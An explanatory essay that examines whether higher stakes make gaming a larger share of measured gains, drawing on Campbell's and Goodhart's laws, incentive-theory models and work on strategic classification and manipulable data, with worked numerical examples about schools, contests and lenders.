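# Whether higher stakes shift the balance from genuine improvement toward gaming

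## What the question asks, and what Campbell's law claims

When a government, company or laboratory attaches rewards or penalties to a number, the people whose work it measures can raise it by doing that work better. They can also raise it while the work stays the same or gets worse, which is usually called gaming. Many people think higher stakes bring more gaming, and they may well be right. The question here is whether gaming also makes up a larger share of the gain as the stakes rise, or whether good work and gaming grow in proportion.

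Suppose a district judges a school only by its pupils' average score on a yearly mathematics test, and the average goes up. The teachers may have taught mathematics better. They may have drilled pupils on the test's layout, so that pupils lose fewer marks to unfamiliar formats but know no more mathematics. The head may have arranged for the weakest pupils to stay at home that day. Or staff may have altered answers or marks, as some did in Chicago and New York.

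The score is the *measure*, which people in machine learning usually call a *proxy*. The pupils' knowledge of mathematics, which the district wants the score to reflect, is the *true quality*. A rise in the measure that comes from a rise in true quality is *genuine improvement*. *Gaming* is raising the measure without raising true quality, and *cheating* is gaming by lying or breaking a rule. So altering answers is cheating, but drilling pupils on the test's layout normally isn't. Real cases are less clear, since some test practice also teaches pupils to read a question properly. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), which deals with automated decision systems in public services, cites work from several disciplines on how hard it is to tell gaming from genuine improvement.

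*Stakes* are how much the measured party gains or loses when the measure changes. They need not be financial. The same paper describes child-welfare caseworkers who manipulated what they entered into a risk-assessment algorithm because they had no other way to regain some discretion over their cases. *Opportunity* is how easy gaming is and how likely it is to go unnoticed. A school that marks its own papers has much more opportunity than one that sends them to outside examiners in sealed envelopes, even if the bonus is the same. If a district introduces the bonus and outside marking in the same year, a drop in cheating would be very weak evidence of how the bonus affects cheating.

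Two further quantities are easy to confuse with stakes. *Optimization pressure* is how hard somebody pushes on the measure. A school can push harder with its bonus unchanged, say by running practice tests every week instead of every month. *Optimizer strength* is how capable that person is at a given level of stakes. A head who knows statistics will find more ways to raise the average than one who doesn't, both good (spotting which pupils misunderstand fractions) and bad (spotting which pupils to send home). Among people, stakes, pressure and strength tend to rise together, because a bigger bonus leads people to work longer and attracts more capable heads. In machine learning, pressure can rise without a change in stakes. Training a model means adjusting it until a chosen number improves, so the measure is the target by definition, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for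 AI* (2020) points out. An engineer can raise the pressure without offering anyone a bonus, by training for longer or by drawing more answers and keeping the one with the top score. Applying a result about longer training to bigger bonuses therefore requires a further argument.

### Four claims that sound like one

"Higher stakes bring gaming" can mean at least four things. The *amount claim* is that higher stakes produce more gaming. The *share claim* is that higher stakes make gaming a larger share of the measured gain. The *reversal claim* is that true quality falls beyond some level of stakes or optimization. The *information claim* is that higher stakes make the measure a worse guide to true quality.

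Suppose a small bonus brings the school 10 points of genuine improvement and 2 points of gaming. The district then raises the bonus, and the measured gain doubles to 24 points. Here are three ways that could have come about:

| Bonus | Genuine improvement | Gaming | Measured gain | Gaming's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 2 | 12 | 17% |
| Large, both double | 20 | 4 | 24 | 17% |
| Large, gaming grows faster | 15 | 9 | 24 | 38% |
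| Large, true quality drops | 6 | 18 | 24 | 75% |

If a larger bonus doubles both genuine improvement and gaming, it increases the amount of gaming but not gaming's share of the total response. An investigator who counted only the gaming would correctly report that it had doubled, but a parent might still want the larger bonus because genuine improvement had doubled too.

Gaming's share of the points goes up exactly when gaming grows by a larger factor than genuine improvement. In the case where gaming reaches 9 points and improvement 15, gaming has grown 4.5 times and improvement 1.5 times. For an official wondering whether the larger bonus was worth it, the added points matter more than the average. Gaming accounts for 7 of the 12 added points, or 58%, well above the 38% in the table.

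Only the last row shows a reversal, where pupils gain less under the large bonus than under the small one, though still more than with no bonus. A reversal can also happen without an increase in gaming. If the large bonus made teachers so nervous that they managed 5 points of improvement and 1 of gaming, true quality would have fallen but the share would not have changed.

The information claim is about differences between schools, which don't show up in averages. Suppose two schools start at the same level. Under the large bonus, one improves by 21 points and does no gaming, while the other improves by 19 and gains 8 more by gaming. The averages are still 20 points of improvement and 4 of gaming, so gaming's share is still a sixth. However, the scores have risen by 21 and 27, so the school that improved less now ranks first. Conversely, if every school gained exactly 9 points by gaming,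 gaming could be a large part of the gain and the ranking would still be correct. But anyone who compared this year's scores with last year's would be misled.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) formally separate some of these claims in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, which studies how the correlation between a goal and a measure changes as someone pushes the measure further. They distinguish a weak law, under which pushing too far is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. The strong law is the reversal claim. The weak law is closer to an extreme form of the information claim, in which a higher score no longer indicates anything better. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur. If such gaps are fairly common, the highest scores tend to be cases with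 a very large gap.

That work assumed that the goal and the discrepancy vary independently. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption and find that dependence between the two does not change the kind of effect when extreme values of both are rare. They also construct an example with overoptimization, in which the goal has few extreme values and the discrepancy has many. *Overoptimization* here means the range in which pushing a proxy further raises the proxy but lowers true quality. Machine-learning researchers have traced curves of that shape. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, use the word more loosely, for pushing a proxy when doing so has become either ineffective or harmful.

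The three large-bonus rows of the table all show the same 24 points, so the measure alone cannot distinguish them. Testing the amount claim requires a count of gaming at two or more levels of stakes. The share claim also requires a measure of genuine improvement in the same units, which in practice means a second test of the same mathematics that nobody has a reason to game. Checking for a reversal requires results from the second test at several levels of stakes, because a rise between two low levels does not rule out a peak at a higher one. The information claim requires results from both tests for many schools at each level, to see whether they still agree. *Dose-response evidence*, a term from pharmacology, is evidence of how people behave at different strengths of an incentive.

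*Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026) simulates healthcare providers that respond to money and to quality. Each sensitivity takes eleven values, giving 121 combinations, and each combination is run 30 times. The program records patients' true health alongside the official performance indicator. The results do not worsen steadily across the grid. With weak incentives, providers ration access. With strong profit pressure, they exaggerate diagnoses and turn away complicated patients. Strong quality pressure suppresses both habits but has some drawbacks for effort and solvency. In the middle of the grid, where the two pressures are balanced, visible metrics improve while providers put off complicated patients (a delay figure of 0.290, against 0.010 for simple ones), and the indicator's alignment with true health is negative, at −0.659. The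 modellers wrote in the behaviour that produces these results, so the results illustrate the kind of record one would want but are not evidence about real hospitals.

### Campbell's law

The best-known claim that pressure on a number corrupts it comes from Donald T. Campbell, an American social psychologist who worked on methods for testing whether social programmes work. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) is mostly about research design, and discusses Campbell's law in about five pages near the end. Campbell had presented a version of it in Hungary in 1974, and the journal *Evaluation and Program Planning* reprinted the paper as Campbell (1979).

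Campbell wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it will be "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He called these "pessimistic laws" and claimed that they held "at least for the U.S. scene". He wrote that he took his evidence seriously, although it was "predominantly anecdotal".

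Campbell's law describes two harms: corruption of the indicator and distortion of the process it is meant to monitor. Police who leave burglaries out of their records corrupt the indicator. They can also distort policing by neglecting crimes that don't count towards the target, even if their records are accurate.

Both laws have the form "the more, the more", with the effect growing as a number is used more in decisions. More use is only roughly the same as higher stakes, because officials might use a number in many small decisions or in a single major one. Campbell seems to have had stakes in mind, since at one point he explains use as having "real implications as far as jobs, money, and power are concerned".

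Of the four claims, the information claim comes closest to the law about indicators. The law about processes is similar to the reversal claim but weaker, because an activity can be somewhat distorted and still do more good than before. Neither law is about the share of the response that is gaming. Both could hold in a school where improvement goes from 10 to 20 and gaming from 2 to 4, which leaves gaming's share unchanged.

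Campbell's opening example is the closest he comes to comparing levels of stakes. Voting in Chicago had elaborate safeguards, while the census had hardly any and people could easily have falsified it. Yet locals distrusted the vote totals and trusted the census, and Campbell thought they were right. He argued that this was because votes had always decided who got jobs and power, whereas until recently nobody had used the census figures for political decisions. The census was less corrupted even though it was easier to falsify, which is some evidence that stakes matter in their own right. But the example compares only two levels of use, each for a different measure, and Campbell reports the reputation of each number without any count of false votes or false census returns.

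The police example concerns clearance rates, the proportion of crimes a department solves. Campbell drew on the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, who found that police recorded some complaints late or not at all. This was hard to check because no independent record of the complaints existed. Plea bargaining distorted the rate further, because a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and Skolnick believed many such confessions were false. Campbell does not make the natural comparison with departments whose superiors did not judge them by clearance rates.

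President Nixon's crackdown on crime at least involved a change over time. Campbell wrote that its main effect was to corrupt the crime statistics, as police under-recorded crimes and moved them into less serious categories. This is about as close as he gets to claiming that higher stakes increase gaming's share of the apparent gain, because "main effect" implies that most of the gain was gaming. But it describes that share at only one level of pressure, and showing a trend would require at least two.

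Campbell described an experiment with achievement tests in Texarkana, where private contractors taught children who had fallen behind and earned fees that depended on each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to specific items on the final test. They argued in their defense that the agreed goal was the score on that one test, which in effect denies that there was any true quality behind the measure. Most people considered this a scandal, although Campbell noted a continuing debate over tutoring on similar items from other tests. He held that test scores are valuable indicators under normal teaching but lose their value once they become the goal of teaching. His claim compares teaching with and without that goal, not different levels of stakes, and Texarkana is an example only of teaching with it.

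In some of Campbell's other cases, the target changed and the distortion changed with it. Soviet factories made their heaviest nails when planners set goals by weight and their smallest when planners set goals by number. Employment-office staff rushed interviews when managers counted cases handled, and favoured the easiest clients when managers counted placements. This is decent evidence that the targets caused the distortions, but the comparison leaves out how much the workers stood to gain or lose.

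In the Vietnam War, early estimates of enemy casualties were unbelievably large and impossible to verify, so the American military switched to counting bodies left on the battlefield, a deliberately conservative figure. Commanders then used the count to rate particular battalions. In Campbell's account, this created a new military goal, having bodies to count, and he connected it with the My Lai massacre of 1968, in which American soldiers killed Vietnamese villagers. If he was right, a count that was harder to invent gave soldiers a reason to kill people, which was far worse than inflating reports. The stakes rose when a count that had described the war was also used to rate units. But Campbell gives no figures from before and after that change, and no source for his reading of the motives of Lieutenant Calley, the officer he names.

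None of these examples covers one measure at several levels of stakes. They reasonably support the claim that using a number for decisions encourages corruption. But the claim that more use brings more corruption rests mostly on Campbell's judgment, and he was choosing from cases where corruption had already been discovered.

### Goodhart's version and Strathern's

People often treat Campbell's law and Goodhart's law as the same. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) considers them independent discoveries of one problem, with Campbell's the earlier. But the differences in their wording matter quite a lot for a question about stakes.

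In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney that a statistical pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" once someone relies on it for control. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopedia entry, he calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited empirical observation.

Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recounts that the Bank of England had found a stable relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The relationship held for both a broad definition of money, £M3, which included interest-bearing deposits, and a narrow one, M1. The Bank made £M3 its main gauge and in 1971 loosened its direct controls on credit. Within a couple of years the relationship for £M3 had broken down, while the one for M1 stayed stable. Other developed countries had similar trouble, and the relationship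 almost always broke down worst for the definition the central bank had chosen. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, cites later cross-country work in which targeted definitions again behaved differently from untargeted ones.

This is a better comparison than most of Campbell's, because the oil shock and inflation of those years affected every definition of money at once. But it still compares only a chosen measure with unchosen ones, not different levels of stakes. It also need not involve gaming. As Goodhart explains it, banks freed from controls competed for deposits by raising the interest they paid, until some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing it again. This increased £M3, although nobody in this account was trying to manipulate the figure. Critics blamed lax monetary policy instead.

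Most people now know Goodhart's law as the sentence "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper about auditing British universities, and credited the idea to Keith Hoskin, who had written on accountability. She was discussing examination results, as FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* also records. Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes less between students as it becomes the expected result.

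Campbell claims that the more a number is used for decisions, the more prone both the number and the activity it measures are to corruption. Goodhart treats pressure as either present or absent, and claims that a statistical relationship tends to fail under it. Strathern writes, without even a "tend to", that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target, although her example has degrees. Taken literally, this popular version implies that raising the stakes makes no difference, because a larger bonus can't further spoil a measure that stopped being good as soon as it became a target.

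### What would count against Campbell's law

Campbell wrote of tendencies, so one indicator that stayed accurate under heavy use would not refute him. He named two candidates, the census and the American cost-of-living index, which seemed to him "relatively immune to distortion". The census is a weak counterexample because, as he noted, hardly anyone had used it politically. The cost-of-living index is a stronger one because he lists it among the indicators that already had a recognized role in decisions. It may have resisted distortion because the workers whose wages follow it do not compile it. If so, the law needs a condition, something like "where the people affected can influence the number". Sidorkin (2016), in *Campbell's Law and the Ethics of Immensurability*, also asks under which conditions the law is in effect. Campbell wanted researchers to study how the relatively immune indicators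 were set up, and to build in watchdogs like the outside evaluator who had exposed the Texarkana contractors.

A proper test of Campbell's law would start with indicators chosen before anyone knew how corrupt they were. Researchers would follow each one as the stakes rose, with the safeguards unchanged, and compare it with an independent measure of the same thing. If the two typically kept agreeing, that would count against the law's claim about indicators. If the activity itself typically improved by the independent measure, with no neglect of the parts that the indicator leaves out, that would count against the law's claim about processes. If corruption jumped when an indicator was first used in decisions but then stayed level as more came to depend on it, that would contradict the claim that greater use brings more corruption. It would still be consistent with the weaker claim that using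 an indicator corrupts it.

If higher stakes doubled both gaming and genuine improvement, that would refute the claim that they increase gaming's share. Campbell never made that claim, so the result would not count against him. His law is testable only if "corruption pressures" is read as a prediction of actual corruption, since pressure can exist without producing any.

Campbell made one forecast that others could check. He thought opinion surveys would remain useful for judging local services if someone developed safeguards, but that respondents would soon know what the surveys were for. In politically organized neighbourhoods, he expected this to lead to campaigns to steer the answers, exaggerated complaints, and efforts comparable to ballot-box stuffing. It would be evidence against his forecast if cities came to rely on such surveys and residents' answers continued to match independent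 records of the services.

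## When stronger incentives change the mix of improvement and gaming

Whether higher stakes increase gaming's share depends on how quickly improvement and gaming each get harder as people do more of them. A small model based on multitask incentive theory is enough to see why. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents this theory for employees with several duties.

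Suppose a district pays a school for its gain in test scores. The gain is m = e + g, where e is the points from genuine improvement and g is the points from gaming. The district pays b per point, or b × m in total, so a higher b means higher stakes. Each activity also has downsides for the school, such as working hours or the risk of a scandal. The school chooses the e and g that maximize its payment minus these downsides, valued in money.

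Suppose e points of improvement cost the school e²/2 and g points of gaming cost 2g². The next point then costs e by improvement and 4g by gaming (the derivatives of the two costs), so each point costs more than the one before. The school continues each activity until the next point costs as much as the reward for it, b, which gives e = b and g = b/4. At b = 1, it gains 1 point by improvement and 0.25 by gaming. At b = 16, it gains 16 and 4. The amount claim is therefore true for this school but the share claim is false, because gaming grows sixteenfold while its share of the points gained stays at 20% throughout.

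If the costs rise with e to the power p and g to the power q, then e grows in proportion to b^(1/(p−1)) and g in proportion to b^(1/(q−1)). Gaming's share of the gain therefore stays constant whenever the two powers are equal, even if they aren't 2. Lowering the cost of gaming raises its share but doesn't make the share vary with the stakes. If gaming cost only g²/4, the school would choose g = 2b, and gaming would make up 67% of the gain at every level of stakes.

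### How gaming's share can rise

Now suppose improvement gets harder faster than gaming does, as is plausible for a school. The first gains may come from replacing a bad textbook and later ones from tutoring pupils who are years behind, while more drilling on the test's layout is the same work repeated. If improvement takes e³/3 units of effort and gaming still takes 2g², another point of improvement takes e², so e = √b, and g is still b/4.

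| Stakes b | Improvement e | Gaming g | Measure m | Gaming's share | True value e − g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 20% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 33% | 1 |
| 16 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% | 0 |

The measure and improvement both rise throughout the table, but gaming rises faster. Between b = 4 and b = 16, the school adds 5 points, 3 of them from gaming.

The last column subtracts a point for each point of gaming, on the assumption that gaming does damage, for instance because drilling takes time from history lessons. True value then peaks at b = 4, and at b = 16 the district pays 128 (16 for each of 8 points) for a true value of zero. If gaming did half as much damage, the peak would come at b = 16. If gaming were useless but harmless, true value would equal e and would never fall. True value therefore rises and then falls only if gaming grows proportionally faster than improvement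 and does some harm. With quadratic costs on both sides, true value would be a fixed multiple of b however harmful gaming was, so raising the stakes would either always help or always hurt.

Gaming's share can also rise because gaming has a fixed cost. Somebody has to learn the trick, or get over their scruples, before gaining any points from it. If we add a one-off cost of 2 for any gaming to the earlier quadratic costs, the school games only when its gain before that cost, b²/8, exceeds 2, which means b is above 4. Just below b = 4, it does no gaming. Just above, it games a full point, so gaming's share jumps from 0 to 20% and true value (again e − g) drops from 4 to 3. As b rises further, the share stays at 20%, and true value is back at 4 by about b = 5.3. Comparing b = 1 with b = 3 would show no gaming, and comparing b = 5 with b = 16 would show a constant share, so neither comparison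 would reveal the jump.

Schools differ in their scruples, so gaming's share would probably rise gradually across a district, even though it jumps at a single school. If the one-off costs were spread evenly from 0 to 8, a sixteenth of schools would game at b = 2, a quarter at b = 4 and all of them at b = 8. Gaming's share across the district would rise from under 2% to 6% and then to 20%. It would stop rising after that because every school would already be gaming.

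### How higher stakes can favour improvement

Conversely, if gaming gets harder faster than improvement does, stronger incentives reduce gaming's share. A district could arrange this with penalties that grow steeply with the size of the deception. Suppose the chance of detection is proportional to g and the fine to g², so that the expected penalty is proportional to g³. Set the cost of gaming at 16g³/3, and that of improvement at e²/2 as before. Then g = √b/4 and e = b, and gaming's share falls from 20% at b = 1 to 11% at b = 4 and 6% at b = 16.

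A weaker penalty would not do this. With quadratic costs and an expected fine of 1 for each gamed point, gaming's share is 0% at b = 1, 16% at b = 4 and 19% at b = 16. The fine stops all gaming while the bonus is small, but not once the bonus exceeds it. A district that raises its bonuses but not its fines should expect gaming's share to rise.

One objection to simply raising fines is that people can also spend money to escape them. In *The Rise of the Regulatory State*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) model firms that can either obey the law or subvert its enforcement, by bribing or intimidating judges or by delaying a trial. Subversion is expensive, so it is worthwhile only when the penalty is large. They argue that this is why very high fines with a very small chance of detection, which look cheap because they save on investigation, rarely work in practice. Their historical case is the United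 States between 1887 and 1917, when regulators took over much of the work of courts that rich companies had corrupted. The result assumes that enough money can subvert justice, though the amount needed differs between courts and regulators. In the school example, a ruinous fine could lead the head to bribe or intimidate the inspector instead of improving the teaching.

Tricks may also have diminishing returns. Suppose g hours of tricks earn 2√g points, while every hour of real work earns half a point. The first hour of tricks earns 2 points, but after four hours the marginal return has fallen to half a point, so the school puts any further time into real work. If it spends 4 hours in total, it gets all 4 of its points from tricks, but if it spends 16 hours, it gets only 4 of its 10 points from them.

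Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, prove something similar for contests such as machine-learning competitions. Contestants divide their time between creative effort, which depends on expertise, and "mechanistic" effort such as brute-force tuning, which raises the score but isn't what the organizer wants. The burden on a contestant depends only on total effort, and both kinds have diminishing returns. Larger gaps between the prizes for successive ranks make every contestant aim for a higher score. Some of the weaker contestants then run out of good mechanistic options and start doing creative work, so fewer contestants rely on mechanistic effort alone.

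But diminishing returns apply to creative effort too. In a steep enough contest, even the most able people, who would otherwise do only creative work, add some routine tuning to keep their rank. Fewer people only game, but those at the top may game more, so gaming's share of the total could rise or fall. Qiu and colleagues also counted techniques in about 1,500 scripts from the competition site Kaggle. Expert coders used roughly 50% more creative techniques than others and about the same number of mechanistic ones. This fits the model's separation of people by ability, but comparing experts with non-experts can't show the effect of steeper prizes.

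Acemoglu, Kremer and Mian (2004) reach the opposite conclusion in *Incentives in Markets, Firms and Governments*. In their model, workers care about how their performance looks to future employers, and strong incentives push them towards unproductive signalling. Competitive markets can't commit to weaker incentives, but firms may be able to by obscuring how much each worker contributed. Extra pressure therefore leads to more signalling in this model, whereas in the other it leads people who were doing no creative work to start doing some.

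Improvement can also have a fixed cost. A new curriculum, for example, is hardly worth adopting for a small bonus. With quadratic costs and a one-off cost of 8 for any improvement, the school only games while b is below 4. Above that, it adopts the curriculum and gains at least 4 points by improvement and at least 1 by gaming, so gaming's share of the gain drops from 100% to 20%. A district that tried a small bonus and saw only gaming might conclude that bonuses produce only gaming, when its bonus was too small to produce improvement.

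### Cut-off targets

Many schemes pay nothing per point and give a fixed prize to everyone above a line. A school that is d points short compares the prize with the lowest cost of gaining d points. If e points of improvement cost e²/2 and g points of gaming cost 2g², the school minimizes its cost by covering 80% of the gap with improvement and 20% with gaming, for a total of 0.4d². A prize of 10 is therefore worth pursuing for schools up to 5 points short. Schools further away don't try, and schools already above the line have no reason to do more. Cut-offs therefore concentrate effort just below the line, provided the prize is all-or-nothing and schools know where they stand.

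Raising the prize to 40 leads schools up to 10 points short to try, but a school 3 points short still closes its gap in the same way as before. A larger prize therefore changes which schools try, while each school's mix of improvement and gaming depends on the size of its gap. If improvement gets harder faster than gaming does, as in the table above, the easiest way to gain 1.25 points is 20% gaming, rising to 33% for 3 points and 50% for 8 points. A prize of 5 attracts schools up to about 3 points short, and a prize of 54 also attracts schools 8 points short, which rely more on gaming. Gaming's share across the district then rises even though no school that was already trying has changed its behaviour.

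Adding targets can reduce total improvement. *Setting Fair Incentives to Maximize Improvement* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) models people who improve just enough to reach the nearest target above them, or do nothing if none is within reach. The model does not include gaming. Suppose two people start at skill levels 0 and 4, each can improve by at most 10, and the only target is at level 10. They improve by 10 and 6. If the organizer adds an easier target at 5, both stop there because it is now the nearest, and total improvement falls from 16 to 6.

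If each additional point costs the same as the last, people choose either improvement or gaming rather than a mix. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) assumes constant costs per point, with a lower cost for gaming. In a single test, people who act at all then only game, whatever the stakes. When tests repeat, improvement has an advantage because skill carries over to later rounds, while the effect of gaming does not. If people keep 80% of a point of skill until the next round and value next round's rewards at 90% of today's, the effective cost of improvement is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28% of its original cost. Improvement can then be worth choosing even if it originally costs three times as much as gaming. If its effective cost is still higher than the cost of gaming, people never choose to improve, wherever the pass mark is set. This condition doesn't depend on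 the size of the reward, so increasing the reward can't make people improve.

When improving is a viable alternative to gaming, what people do depends on how high the passing threshold is and how far they are from it. If the threshold is fairly low, people within reach of it improve and the rest do nothing. If it is of middling height, people close to it improve, those further away game the test, and those further still give up. If it is very high, nobody improves, because maintaining that much skill takes more effort than the reward is worth. Huang and colleagues recommend a sequence of tests with rising rewards, and prove that under mild conditions it can lead people to any level of skill through honest effort. In their model people keep improving after they pass a test, while in Ahmadi and colleagues' model they stop, which is why extra targets help in the first model and can hurt in the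 second.

### What a decision-maker who expects gaming will do

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, reach the opposite conclusion about the people nearest the line. Their model resembles a bank that lends to everybody above a certain credit score. Applicants can manipulate their score, improve their finances or do nothing. Manipulation and improvement each have a fixed cost and raise the score by a random amount, but improvement costs more and tends to raise it further. Applicants just below the line manipulate, since even a small boost will probably get them over it. Those further down improve if improvement costs little enough. If it is expensive, everybody who acts at all manipulates.

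I think the disagreement with Huang and colleagues comes down to time.

The bank's case involves a single decision, so skill earns nothing extra for outlasting a trick. A flat cost also makes the lower-cost trick most attractive where a small boost is enough.

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh don't vary how much a loan is worth, but their decision rule implies that higher stakes can favor improvement. Suppose improvement gives an applicant an 80% chance of acceptance at a cost of 0.5, and manipulation gives a 50% chance at a cost of 0.1. If acceptance is worth 1, improvement nets 0.3 and manipulation 0.4, so the applicant manipulates. If acceptance is worth 2, improvement nets 1.1 and manipulation 0.9, so the applicant improves. Higher stakes favor the method that is more likely to work, so they would favor manipulation if it were more reliable than improvement.

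In their main result, a bank that expects applicants to respond sets a higher cutoff than one that takes scores at face value. This makes manipulation by unqualified applicants less successful. When improvement is relatively easy, both qualified and unqualified applicants improve more, but when it is hard, the higher cutoff produces no improvement. Qualified applicants also manipulate more, because the higher cutoff excludes some who would otherwise have passed without manipulating. Their manipulation doesn't hurt the bank, which profits from lending to them.

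The proof assumes that scores have symmetric, bounded distributions that overlap between the qualified and the unqualified, that manipulation works equally well for both groups, and that improvement works better for the qualified. It also places several conditions on the sizes of the boosts. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh relaxed some of these assumptions in simulations based on American credit-score data, with costs of 0.3 for improvement and 0.2 for manipulation. Unqualified applicants still improved more under the bank that anticipated them. They also manipulated less, except that manipulation rose slightly when fewer than about a quarter of the group was initially qualified. Among qualified applicants, the result held only in groups where most people were qualified. In the other groups, the anticipating bank set a lower cutoff, and qualified applicants' improvement and manipulation both fell.

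Raising the threshold makes the test harder but doesn't increase the reward for passing it. The result therefore shows that test designers can change the mix of improvement and gaming while the stakes stay the same. It doesn't show that higher stakes bring improvement.

### Which scoring rules can induce real effort

A designer can also change what goes into the score. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask under what conditions at least one scoring rule can get people to put their effort where the designer wants it. In their example, a teacher grades a test and homework. A student with a fixed number of hours can study, which raises both marks, or cheat on the test, or copy the homework.

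Suppose each hour of study adds 2 points to a student's test mark and 2 to the homework mark, each hour of cheating adds 3 to the test mark, and each hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark. If only the test counts, the student cheats. If the two marks count equally, an hour of study adds 2 points to the average and an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5, so the student studies. Study is better here because it raises both marks, even though it raises each one more slowly. If the test counts for 90%, an hour of cheating adds 2.7 points to the weighted average, more than the 2 from study, so the student cheats again.

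No set of weights will induce the student to study if gaming is efficient enough. Suppose cheating and copying each add 5 points an hour. The student can then replace an hour of study with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, get the same marks, and use the remaining 12 minutes to raise them further. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that some set of weights will induce the desired effort whenever the student can't replace it with less effort of other kinds and still do at least as well on every mark. They also prove that if any rule that never penalizes higher marks can induce a given mix of effort, a simple weighted sum can too.

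Multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't change what the student does, because they have a fixed number of hours. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that the model can use a cost per hour instead of fixed hours, and that the student then behaves as if they had some particular number of hours. In that version, higher stakes would have the same effect as giving the student more hours. The number of hours doesn't affect whether some set of weights can get the student to study rather than game the grade, but it can affect which weights do. A teacher who makes the grade count for more may therefore have to rebalance the test and the homework. The teacher also has to know how effort turns into marks, and the theorem covers only one student, or a class in which everyone is alike.

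## What higher stakes do to the information in a measure

The models so far describe how one school or one applicant divides its effort. A district that compares schools has another problem, because schools that are good at gaming can outscore better ones as the stakes rise. Suppose school A's true average is 70 and school B's is 72. For each unit of incentive, A can add 5 points by gaming and B can add only 2. B still leads by 73 to 72.5 at half a unit, but A leads by 75 to 74 at a full unit.

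In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) study this problem in general. They call what a person would do if nobody were judging them the *natural action*, and how easily the person can go beyond it their *gaming ability*. An observer sees only the final action, which depends on both. As the stakes rise, or as manipulation gets easier, the observer learns more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. Frankel and Kartik derive this result from assumptions about how people behave, not from known cases of gaming.

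They also find that showing the action to additional observers can make it less informative for the existing ones. Suppose landlords start checking credit scores that only banks used before. Each point is now worth more to borrowers, so they work harder on their scores, and the scores become less informative to the banks, even though the banks have changed nothing. The same could happen to a firm's figures as more investors and customers watch them, whether people or AI systems run the firm.

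### A lender that keeps re-fitting its rule

In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2021) add someone who acts on the measure, such as a lender that sets credit limits. A borrower has a natural action η (eta), which here is also the true quality the lender cares about, and a gaming ability γ (gamma). The lender sees only the borrower's score, x, and sets the limit by the rule Y = βx + β₀. The slope β is how much each point of the score raises the limit, and β₀ is a constant that makes the limit right on average. The lender loses (Y − η)², so it wants Y to equal η, while the borrower wants a high Y.

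Suppose the borrower values each unit of Y at mγ, and pushing the score d points above η costs them d²/2. One more point then brings in mβγ and costs d, so the borrower stops at d = mβγ. The score is therefore

x = η + mβγ.

In slides for the same project, Frankel and Kartik (2020) use "gaming ability" to cover skill, what a person privately gains from a better decision, and how willing they are to cheat.

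The parameter m stands for the stakes in one version of the model and for how easy gaming is in another, and people behave in exactly the same way in both. Doubling the stakes therefore has the same effect on the score as making gaming half as hard. Someone testing Campbell's law couldn't tell from a drop in the score's information whether the stakes had risen or gaming had become easier. But a lender could offset a doubling of the stakes by making gaming twice as hard.

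The lender's expected loss has two parts. The first, *lost information*, is the average squared error of the best linear prediction of η from x, which is imperfect because x also contains γ. The second, *misallocation*, is the average squared gap between that prediction and the limit the lender's rule actually gives. The two parts add up to the whole loss because the errors of the best linear prediction are uncorrelated with x.

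For a worked example, let η and γ each have a variance of 1 and no correlation, and write s for m. The score then has variance 1 + s²β², and the slope of the best prediction is

1/(1 + s²β²).

With these variances, the same number is also the share of the variation in η that the score explains.

Before the lender uses the score, nobody has a reason to game it, so x = η and the data show a slope of 1. A naive lender adopts that slope, and borrowers respond. At s = 1 the lender's loss is then 1, the same as if it ignored the score and gave everyone the average limit. At s = 2 the loss is 4, so the lender would be much better off ignoring the score.

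The lender notices and re-fits its rule. At s = 1, the new data give a slope of 0.5. Once the lender adopts that slope, borrowers game less, and the next re-fit gives 0.8. Further re-fits give 0.61, then 0.73, and the slope settles at about 0.68, where re-fitting gives the same slope again. Frankel and Kartik call this a *fixed point*. It solves s²β³ + β = 1, which gives a slope of 0.5 at s = 2. Doubling the stakes therefore cuts the share of η's variation that the score explains from 68% to 50%, and raises the share for γ from 32% to 50%.

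The score loses less information because the lender re-fits. If the lender had kept the slope at 0.68 when the stakes doubled, the score would have explained only 35% of the variation in η.

Re-fitting doesn't always converge, however. In this example, a lender that fully re-fits after every round reaches the fixed point only if s is no more than 2. At s = 3, it eventually alternates between slopes of about 0.87 and 0.13. To reach the fixed point at 0.40, it would have to move only part of the way to the new fit each time.

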